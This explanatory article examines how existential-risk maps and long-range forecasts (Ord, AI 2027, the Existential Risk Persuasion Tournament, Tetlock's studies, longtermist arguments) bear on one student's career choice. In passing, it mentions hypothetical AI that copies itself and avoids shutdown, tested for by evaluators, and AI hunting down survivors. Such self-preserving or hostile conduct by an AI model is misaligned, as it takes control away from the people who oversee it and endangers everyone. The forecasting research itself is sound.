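# How existential-risk and long-range scenarios should inform career and research choices

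## What scenario maps are and how they reach career and research choices

Some people choose what to study, where to work or which research question to pursue by asking which catastrophes or transformations may lie ahead. The practice grew out of the study of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Much of this thinking now concerns advanced AI.

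A student in autumn 2026 might have offers for a six-year doctorate, ending in 2032, and a junior job in AI policy that starts the following month. If she expects AI systems to outdo human researchers by 2029, the doctorate may prepare her for a world that no longer exists when she graduates. If she expects that in 2050, she may be able to spare six years for training. If she thinks an engineered virus is more likely than AI to end civilisation, she may want neither offer. She might then turn to other people's descriptions of the future, and would have to decide how much they should influence her choice.

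### What counts as an existential risk

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sorted dangers in *Existential Risks* (2002) by how many people they threaten and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and "terminal", meaning that the victims die or suffer damage they cannot recover from. Bostrom kept the term existential risk for dangers both global and terminal, which would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not qualify, nor would a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, because humanity could recover from either.

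Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, added the requirement that an existential risk affect all or nearly all future generations. He also specified that extinction must be premature. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that this qualifier is needed because the physics of the universe will eventually end humanity whatever anyone does, so only an early end can matter to a decision. Besides extinction, Bostrom listed three other kinds of existential catastrophe, in which intelligent life continues at least for a time: humanity might never reach technological maturity, might reach it in an irreparably flawed form, or might reach it and then ruin its prospects.

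"Risk" here depends on what people know at the time. Bostrom's example is the first atomic test. Some of the people involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which is now known to have been impossible. He still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could rule out the disaster then.

"Potential" is harder to define because it depends on a view of what humanity is for. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) call the 2002 definition perhaps the most canonical to date. They trace it to a form of utilitarianism that calls for as much well-being in the universe as possible, and to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits. Bostrom's 2002 scheme accordingly counts it as an existential disaster if humans survive but can never develop into "posthumanity". Someone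 who would be content with a million good years of ordinary human life on Earth can share his fear of extinction without agreeing that this outcome is an existential disaster.

### Forecasts, scenarios and maps

A scenario map is a set of scenarios that people use to decide what to prepare for. Each scenario describes a course of events, and its author may or may not say how likely it is. A forecast, by contrast, attaches a probability to an event that somebody can later check. Superforecasters are people who have proven accurate on forecasting questions that resolve within months or a few years.

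People can easily mistake a scenario for a forecast. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The whole story has about an 11% chance of happening, even though it may be the most likely single path anyone can write down.

The shortest of the well-known maps is a table of probabilities. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave his own very rough estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, and 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* reproduces them. Ord puts the risk from AI that its makers fail to align with human aims at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. All natural risks together come to 1 in 10,000. His total is 1 in 6, and AI accounts for more than half of it. The table contains no story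 and no dates within the century, so the student could learn from it which danger Ord thinks is largest, but not whether to expect it before 2032. The philosopher Will MacAskill puts the risk of extinction this century at around 1%, but his estimate covers less than Ord's, which also includes catastrophes that some people survive but humanity never recovers from.

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues in April 2025, is nearly the reverse, a month-by-month narrative about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up AI research. In the story, AI help makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026 and can triple its pace by January 2027. Over the rest of that year, the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending.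 The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. One team member had also written a scenario in 2021 that, by the team's own account, got many things wrong but was surprisingly successful overall.

*AI 2027* described its story as a best guess, not a recommendation. A note added in November 2025, which many readers seem to have needed, explained that 2027 had been the modal year in its forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work), and that the medians were somewhat later. The mode is the single most likely year, while the median is the year by which the chance reaches 50%. A forecaster can give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably not arrive before 2030. For someone considering a six-year doctorate, the median and the spread around it matter much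 more than the mode.

A forecaster's timelines are a probability distribution over the date at which transformative AI arrives. Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of technological progress. But people who give dates often mean a different milestone, so their dates are not interchangeable. A 2017 survey that 80,000 Hours cites asked researchers about machines that could do all work tasks better than humans. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon* refers to agents that can complete multi-week projects on a computer, and suggests that many people would already count these as AGI.

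Governments also produce scenario maps. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an official security assessment, written for people who keep services running in an emergency. The accompanying *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) counts 95 risks, among them floods, power cuts and attacks on infrastructure. Officials place each risk in a likelihood band, from below 0.2% to above 25%, and score its impact from 1 to 5. They look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but only two for malicious threats, which change faster. For each risk, they describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Hospitals and water companies can use this scenario for planning, but officials don't present it as the most likely outcome.

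The register and Ord's table could both be right about pandemics because they estimate the likelihood of different outcomes. Officials give a pandemic from an unknown pathogen a 5–25% likelihood within five years, meaning a disease that makes up to half the population ill and strains British health services for years. If even the bottom of that range held for a century, the chance of at least one such pandemic would be about 64%. Ord puts the chance of a naturally arising pandemic from which humanity never recovers at 1 in 10,000 over the same century.

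The two maps differ on AI even after their units are converted to match. The guide treats AI as a "chronic" risk, a slow pressure like climate change or antimicrobial resistance, which officials assess by a separate method. It also mentions that AI can help cyber attackers. In reply to a parliamentary question in February 2026 about scenarios in which people lose control of AI, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence* that a separate AI risk register at the science and technology department covers them. A student who read only the guide would have little idea that some people rank AI first among the risks.

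### How maps reach people

Career advice is the most direct channel. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit, researches which problems are most pressing and helps people find jobs that address them. It offers free one-to-one advice, runs a job board and has over 500,000 newsletter subscribers. In 2025 it made AI its main focus. Ord is one of its trustees. The article that reproduces his table of probabilities argues, within a few pages, that safeguarding the future is the top area for anyone who wants a career with a big positive impact.

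80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to help reduce existential risk* gives practical steps for choosing a risk, then an approach (research, government and nonprofit work seem the most promising to the organisation), then a next step such as graduate study or a job application. Its rule of thumb is that impact is roughly how pressing the issue is multiplied by the person's ability to contribute.

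Funders influence these choices less visibly. A foundation that ranks AI first can pay for fellowships and jobs, so a ranking like Ord's can shape the openings available to a student who has never heard of him. Sometimes the same people work on scenarios and direct money and talent. Kokotajlo and colleagues list Jonas Vollmer as a team member who gave feedback on their scenario and helped run its exercises. He also helps manage an AI venture fund and philanthropic foundation, and he co-founded a global talent programme. 80,000 Hours also suggests that individuals become funders by "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating to organisations that work on these risks.

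Scenario maps influence the questions scholars ask through research agendas. Beard and Torres describe how early scholars of existential risk sorted dangers by primary cause (an asteroid, an engineered virus, a misdirected AI) and traced the path from cause to catastrophe to find a point where someone could interrupt it. A doctoral student who inherits that scheme will probably study one hazard. Beard and Torres also describe a later approach that starts from global systems, which might lead her to ask instead why food supply or government fails under many kinds of shock.

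Universities then become a base for work on a scenario map. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute within Oxford's philosophy department in 2005, and researchers at Cambridge and MIT helped to found institutes of their own. At such institutes, a student can find supervisors and reading lists that take the map as a starting point. Career advisers also direct people to universities. 80,000 Hours, for example, suggests research in fields that include machine learning, epidemiology, security studies and China studies.

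### From a scenario to a choice

To get from Ord's 1 in 10 estimate to a signed contract, the student considers in turn the probability, the stakes, how the problem compares with others, the timing, and which training or topic to pursue, and then chooses.

She begins with how likely the scenario is. 80,000 Hours gives an example of such an estimate. The 2017 survey suggested a 75% chance of high-level machine intelligence by the end of the century and a 5% chance that its arrival would turn out extremely badly, for instance in human extinction. Multiplying these gives about 4%, less than half of Ord's figure for AI. Bostrom concedes that no rigorous statistical method yields precise probabilities for such speculative scenarios, but adds that a risk that is hard to quantify is not necessarily negligible. Where people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the model for estimating them,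 they face deep uncertainty, which makes this first step in her reasoning weak.

She can do little with a probability of catastrophe until she knows how much would be lost. If 10 billion people are alive in mid-century, a 3% chance that everyone dies amounts to 300 million expected deaths. Under longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily or most heavily in present choices, she would also count everyone who might have lived afterwards, which raises the expected loss by many orders of magnitude.

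The size of the stakes is only one factor in choosing a problem to work on. 80,000 Hours compares problems by scale, solvability (how easy it is to make progress) and neglectedness (how few people and how little money already go to them). In its AGI primer, it estimates that only a few thousand people work full time on the risks of advanced AI, compared with millions on conventional social problems such as international development or climate change.

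Timing matters because it affects leverage, meaning how much a given effort would change the outcome if a particular scenario came true. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, three years in a policy office might have some leverage over how it goes, while an unfinished thesis might have very little. But according to the primer, unusually good opportunities should continue for one to ten years after AGI appears, so someone who finishes a doctorate in 2032 could still be in time unless that window turns out to be short.

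The date also affects how long she should train. Career capital is the stock of skills, credentials, contacts and savings that raises what a person can do later, and a doctorate builds it slowly. The organisation's general guide to existential-risk careers lists graduate study among the good next steps. According to the AGI primer, which assumes that AGI before 2030 is likely enough to act on, most beginners will need at least one to three years to build relevant skills, and finishing college or a master's in machine learning are worthwhile detours. If she chooses the doctorate, the same reasoning applies to her topic, since a thesis on the labour market of 2045 and a thesis on inspecting AI laboratories suit different futures.

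She chooses between the two actual offers only after that. The choice depends partly on personal fit, meaning how productive she would be in a given job compared with others who might do it. It also depends on what she could fall back on if the scenario never happens, a case the primer tells everyone to prepare for.

### Accurate, useful to a field, useful to one person

There are three separate questions about a scenario map: whether it is accurate, whether a whole field should follow it, and whether a particular student should follow it. People often treat evidence about one of these questions as an answer to another.

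A scenario map can be accurate without helping anyone choose a career or research topic. Bostrom mentions the possibility that a collapse of the vacuum, starting in some remote galaxy, destroys everything without warning. Even if he had its probability exactly right, it wouldn't guide anyone's career, because no effort could affect it. A map can also be useful if its predictions turn out wrong. *AI 2027* calls accurate prediction of the kind of future it describes an impossible task, but defends the attempt by comparing it to US military war games over Taiwan, which turn up questions that planners had missed even when events take another course.

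A field can spread its people across scenarios in a way that a single student can't. If a hundred people want to reduce the risk from AI but disagree about when it will arrive, some can take policy jobs now while others spend six years becoming experts, so the group is prepared for both cases. The student's choice also depends on what she is good at. Suppose, as a crude approximation, that Ord's figures measure how pressing each problem is, so that AI at 1 in 10 counts three times as much as engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. If she would be four times as productive in pandemic work as in AI policy, the rule of thumb from 80,000 Hours favours pandemics, four to three, even though the scenario map hasn't changed. She can't get that factor of four from Ord's table. The primer suggests looking for it through small tests of the work, then making a guess, trying the job for three to twelve months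 and reconsidering.

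## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Before the student lets Ord's 1 in 10 estimate, or anyone's date for AGI, influence her choice, she might ask how accurate similar forecasts have been. There is little evidence on this, because most such forecasts are about years that haven't arrived yet, and the people who made the older ones seldom wrote them down in a form anyone could check.

### Why long-range forecasts are hard to score

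In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser investigated how accurate past long-range forecasts had been for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He reported in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that he had learned little of value from past exercises. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not define "reliable". Others are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000, but the two sources that might be used to check it disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

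Most forecasters also did not say how confident they were. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time judged her knowledge well if she gave each one a 50% chance, but badly if she gave each one a 90% chance.

AI forecasts are even harder to score because they use different milestones, and a forecaster might be right about one and wrong about another. In a 2022 tournament described below, one question about AGI depends on whether Bostrom affirms that it exists. A survey of the same participants defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transform the world about as much. It defined transformative AI by whether world output in some year exceeds 115% of its previous peak.

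A standard measure of accuracy for forecasts that are precise enough is the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Researchers average the scores over many questions because a single good score could be luck.

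Scoring forecasts against outcomes is of little use for extinction, because nobody would be left to do the scoring if it happened, and the scores would barely distinguish between forecasters if it didn't. Suppose one forecaster gives human extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance and another gives it 0.38%. If people are still here in 2100, the first scores 0.0009 and the second about 0.00001, both almost perfect. Someone who had found the two equally credible would then have reason to favour the second by odds of only about 1.03 to 1 (99.62% divided by 97%).

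### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Those two figures are the median answers of real AI experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute collected them in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Over four stages, they revised their forecasts and written arguments with teammates. The organisers wanted to see whether the two groups could persuade each other, and whether people with a good record on short-run forecasts held distinctive views about the long run.

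The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they gave prizes for good written arguments. For forecasts about years after 2030, they also used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants guess what other experts and superforecasters will predict and score better the closer they come. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, there is evidence that people who do well at this also forecast accurately over short periods. It is unknown whether they also do so over long periods.

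The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall medians in the table. The experts' figure for nuclear extinction comes from the discussion beneath it.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
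|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, almost twice the chance they gave AI, but thought them only about a fifth as likely as AI to cause extinction. The blog Astral Codex Ten suggests this is because people in bunkers or on remote islands might survive a nuclear war, whereas an AI system could deliberately hunt down survivors. The superforecasters' medians for the remaining causes of extinction were far lower, at 0.01% for engineered pathogens, 0.0043% for causes outside human control and 0.0018% for natural pathogens.

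Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI is about 26 times the superforecasters' figure, but his definition is broader and his period runs to 2120, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Ord also ranks engineered pandemics far above nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought extinction from nuclear war was about seven times as likely as from an engineered pathogen.

Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and did so more freely where they were less likely to be embarrassed by a poor score. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also expected other people's long-run forecasts to be higher than they were.

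The tournament's format may have contributed. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more concerned about AI than most, complained that participants had to spread their efforts to persuade each other over 59 questions. He would have preferred a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many of his fellow superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Another participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from teammates, most of whom were identified only by anonymous usernames. The tournament also lost 51% of its experts, compared with 19% of its superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusual.

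Disagreement about when AGI will arrive doesn't explain much of the gap either. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked people to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high as the superforecasters' figure.

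Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers, a measure called reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates of risk. In the top fifth of each group, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts. This is weak evidence for the lower figures, partly because the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters were also better than experts at predicting superforecasters' answers, but not at predicting experts' answers. They are a small community who have often discussed forecasts with each other, so reciprocal scoring may have rewarded familiarity.

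Estimates of very low probabilities also depend on wording. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. One of its employees thought the effect would be weaker among experts, who had already considered the subject, and superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. A reader replied that even a much weaker effect could change the headline figures a lot. That seems right, and a good reason not to give much weight to the difference between 0.38% and, say, 0.2%.

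### Twenty-two people who disagreed

If the tournament gave people too many questions and too little time, a smaller group with more time might do better. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's attempt at this in April and May 2023. The researchers recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff helped find the worried experts.

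Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. At the end, members of each group could summarise the other side's arguments well, but their forecasts had barely moved. The forecasts counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years as an existential catastrophe. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of one from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

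The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

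Their example of a fairly informative crux shows why people may still disagree widely after a good question is answered. A skeptic starts with a 1% chance of catastrophe and gives the crux a 20% chance of coming true. Her estimate rises to 3.37% if it does and falls to 0.41% if it doesn't. The average of these, weighted by 20% and 80%, must still be 1%, because if she expected to become more worried, she should already be more worried. Even if the crux comes true, her estimate stays well below 20%.

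The two groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. Both thought it likely (90% for skeptics and 88% for the worried group) that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Over the next thousand years, skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried participant expected this in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450.

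Rosenberg and colleagues traced some of the disagreement to different starting points. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Neither starting point is a prediction that anyone can score in 2030, which helps explain why more discussion of near-term AI didn't bring the groups together.

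### What had come true by 2025

Some of the tournament's shorter-range forecasts now provide evidence of the participants' skill, because 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had nearly identical scores. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Members of the educated public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

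But the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

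The forecasters' biggest surprises were in AI. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
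| Score on MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A person who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance has a Brier score of 0.95 on it, and one who gave it 8.6% has a score of 0.84. Both did far worse than a forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25. The experts came closer on all four results, which is some reason to trust them more on AI. But the same wave of progress in AI probably lay behind all four, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

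The forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the two groups' median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million.

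The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, none of them statistically significant. Both worried and unworried participants scored well. With only 38 questions scored, the institute could have missed a modest relationship, but so far neither the student nor anyone else can use the participants' records to say whether 0.38% or 3% is the better estimate for 2100.

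### Forecasts that have had 25 years to come true

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote both the tournament paper and the study of 22 people, had also collected forecasts that experts on world politics made in 1988 and 1997. The last came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts at 5, 10 and 25 years in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

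Only 13 forecasters took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers after a verified test. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change or regions would secede. Tetlock chose these questions because such things rarely change and have known causes, which gave forecasters a fair chance. In both years, he left out implausible nuclear candidates such as Iceland, because including them would have made everyone seem more accurate.

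The table gives average Brier scores for specialists in each topic, the other forecasters and two simple rules. The base-rate rule gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which change happened. Nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known that share, so the rule has an unfair advantage.

| Forecast | Specialists | Others | "No change" rule | Base-rate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
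| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Specialists in nuclear weapons did well at predicting which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did and 9% to those that didn't, while other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. When specialists put a country's chance above 50%, they were also wrong less often, 23% of the time against 45% for the others. Specialists in borders had no such advantage, and errors grew with time about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

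So some people can forecast some subjects 25 years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues claim little more than that, and they acknowledge that they chose easy questions in a calm period. Only four of the 1988 forecasters were nuclear specialists. Participants also had to choose from probabilities ten percentage points apart, and 65% of their answers were zero. More importantly for the student, the forecasters could draw on decades of experience with countries that had sought or given up nuclear weapons, while nobody has comparable experience of transformative AI.

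The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance of nuclear war within 25 years. Specialists put it at 11% and the others at 18%, and the specialists scored better because no war occurred. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). A single event could therefore have reversed the ranking, even though the specialists' record would have looked excellent until it happened.

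For dangers like this, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score. A forecaster who gave probability f to an event that happens gets −ln(f), and lower scores are again better. Suppose one person gave a disaster a 10% chance, another gave it 1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are fairly close, at 0.81 and 0.98, but their logarithmic scores are 2.3 and 4.6. The logarithmic score gives forecasters a much stronger reason not to dismiss a rare disaster, though it still can't produce a score for extinction.

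Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from a study he commissioned of old technology forecasts, which might seem a closer guide to AI. Mullins completed the study in 2018, after aiming for at least 400 forecasts made ten or more years ahead, from serious sources written between about 1965 and 2007. The scoring was flawed because Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast correctly described, as far as anyone could tell, which antennas would make up the stations for deep-space communication in 1985, but Mullins scored it as 13 years out because the antennas were already in place in 1972. A 1978 forecast that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would have registered jobs in 1990 also counted as a failure, although the true figure was 58.5%. The student could learn very little from the study's overall success rate.

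The expert forecasts that Tetlock published in 2005 were not very accurate even one or two years ahead, but they were only slightly worse at three to five years. On Tetlock's measure, experts accounted for roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes at the shorter range and about 13% at the longer. Tetlock and a co-author later wrote that expert accuracy had fallen toward chance five years out, but Muehlhauser went back to the figures and found a smaller drop than he had expected.

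### How views about AI have moved

The tournament's participants gave their final answers in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and some of their forecasts soon looked too conservative. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2060, and experts 2045, for an AI passing a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. By mid-2023, the guess on Astral Codex Ten was that this would happen by the 2030s. Superforecasters also expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by 2024, but a leak in 2023 put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million.

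Estimates of danger moved in both directions over the same period. On Metaculus, a website where people enter and update forecasts, the chance of a catastrophe from AI rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later. The institute asked a few tournament participants again in May 2023, and most of them kept their old answers. Meanwhile, the worried half of the 22-person study became somewhat less worried. Six of them lowered their estimates, and three of those six cited the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after GPT-4. GPT-4 had made powerful AI seem closer but also made a serious response seem more likely, so a forecaster who expects AI sooner doesn't necessarily think disaster is more likely.

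A sharper test of the dates will come in 2030. Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. Both figures look low after the benchmark results. But a high score on a mathematics test is a different achievement from an AI that can replace most workers, so missing the first doesn't establish how far off the forecasters are on AGI.

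### What these errors mean for a choice made now

A student planning a six-year doctorate should allow for the possibility that AI will learn to do parts of her intended work sooner than the typical forecaster expects. In 2022, superforecasters gave less than a 10% chance, on average, to AI test results that were achieved within three years, and even experts gave them only about 25%. She shouldn't correct for that error by subtracting a fixed number of years from every timeline she sees. The same forecasters expected cheap hydrogen too early, and obstacles similar to those that delayed it may also slow the adoption of AI.

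She can check whether her decision changes when she uses another forecaster's probabilities of disaster. Suppose again that she would be four times as productive in pandemic work as in AI policy. Ord's figures favoured pandemic work by four to three. The superforecasters' chances of extinction, 0.38% for AI and 0.01% for engineered pathogens, favour AI policy by more than nine to one. Their chances of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, 2.13% for AI and 0.8% for engineered pathogens, favour pandemic work by about three to two. Her choice between the jobs therefore depends on which harm she counts, and she could not settle that with more accurate forecasts.

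Some decisions are less sensitive to disagreements between forecasters. The organisers asked tournament participants how they would divide the time of 100 additional researchers among the various risks. Superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight, yet both groups gave AI the largest share. When asked to divide $50 billion as if nobody were spending anything on these risks yet, superforecasters ended up putting nuclear risk first. They may have thought that AI was underfunded for the size of the risk, even if it wasn't the largest danger. The answer about additional researchers is more relevant to someone deciding where to add one more person.

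She can also use the forecasts that will resolve while she is training. If she starts the doctorate this autumn, the tournament's 2030 questions and most of the cruxes from the 22-person study will resolve in about her fourth year. She could write down now which results would make her change topic or leave early, and how likely she thinks each one is. Otherwise, like the participants, she may decide that whatever happened by 2030 fits the view she already had.

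## How much the size of a catastrophe should count

The student's choice between AI policy and pandemic work depends on whether she counts only extinction or any disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. To decide, she has to ask how much worse it would be if everyone died than if most people did.

*High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) begins with the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 comparison of a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. Killing the last 1% adds very little to the death toll, but Parfit thought it would make the war many times worse, because all the people who might have lived afterwards would never exist.

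### The expected-value argument

The expected value of an option is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, all added up. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use it to turn Parfit's thought into a calculation. Suppose that a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) people will live if humanity avoids extinction in the near future. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then do as much good as saving a million lives.

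"The Case for Strong Longtermism" argues that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future, from about a century ahead. The paper defends this view only for the weightiest decisions, but these include career choice. In its example, a graduate called Adam can train as a development economist or as an AI safety researcher, and the paper concludes that the safety training is better in expectation.

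They reach 10¹⁴ future people by assuming ten billion people per century for a million years, roughly as long as a mammalian species typically lasts. Their main estimate, 10²⁴, allows for some chance that people settle other planets or that conscious beings come to exist in computers. For comparison, they use malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000. The table gives the expected number of lives saved per $100 under three estimates of the number of future people. The figure for nets ignores any long-run effects.

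| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ people | 10¹⁸ people | 10¹⁴ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the smallest estimate, only AI safety is still more cost-effective than the nets, and its evidence is the weakest. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. They consider both figures conservative but acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the cost-effectiveness of this work.

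The argument also assumes that people in the distant future count as much as people now. If the student discounted welfare by 1% for every year of delay, a life a thousand years from now would count for about 1/21,000 of a life today. Most moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting. Fewer would agree that it is a loss when a happy person never comes into existence. Someone who denies this can still think extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but not that the missing generations make it worse. Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI might leave a huge population living under a bad ruler, human or artificial, and that preventing this would improve lives that somebody was going to live anyway.

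### Bostrom's "maxipok" rule

Bostrom proposed that anyone trying to do good impartially should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He called this rule "maxipok".

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example in which following Maxipok does harm. Terrorists have a 1% chance of killing everyone with advanced bioweapons this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but would also make all later civilisation 5% less valuable by entrenching authoritarian control. If a future in which humanity survives without this government is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Under Maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because only the chance of avoiding catastrophe counts.

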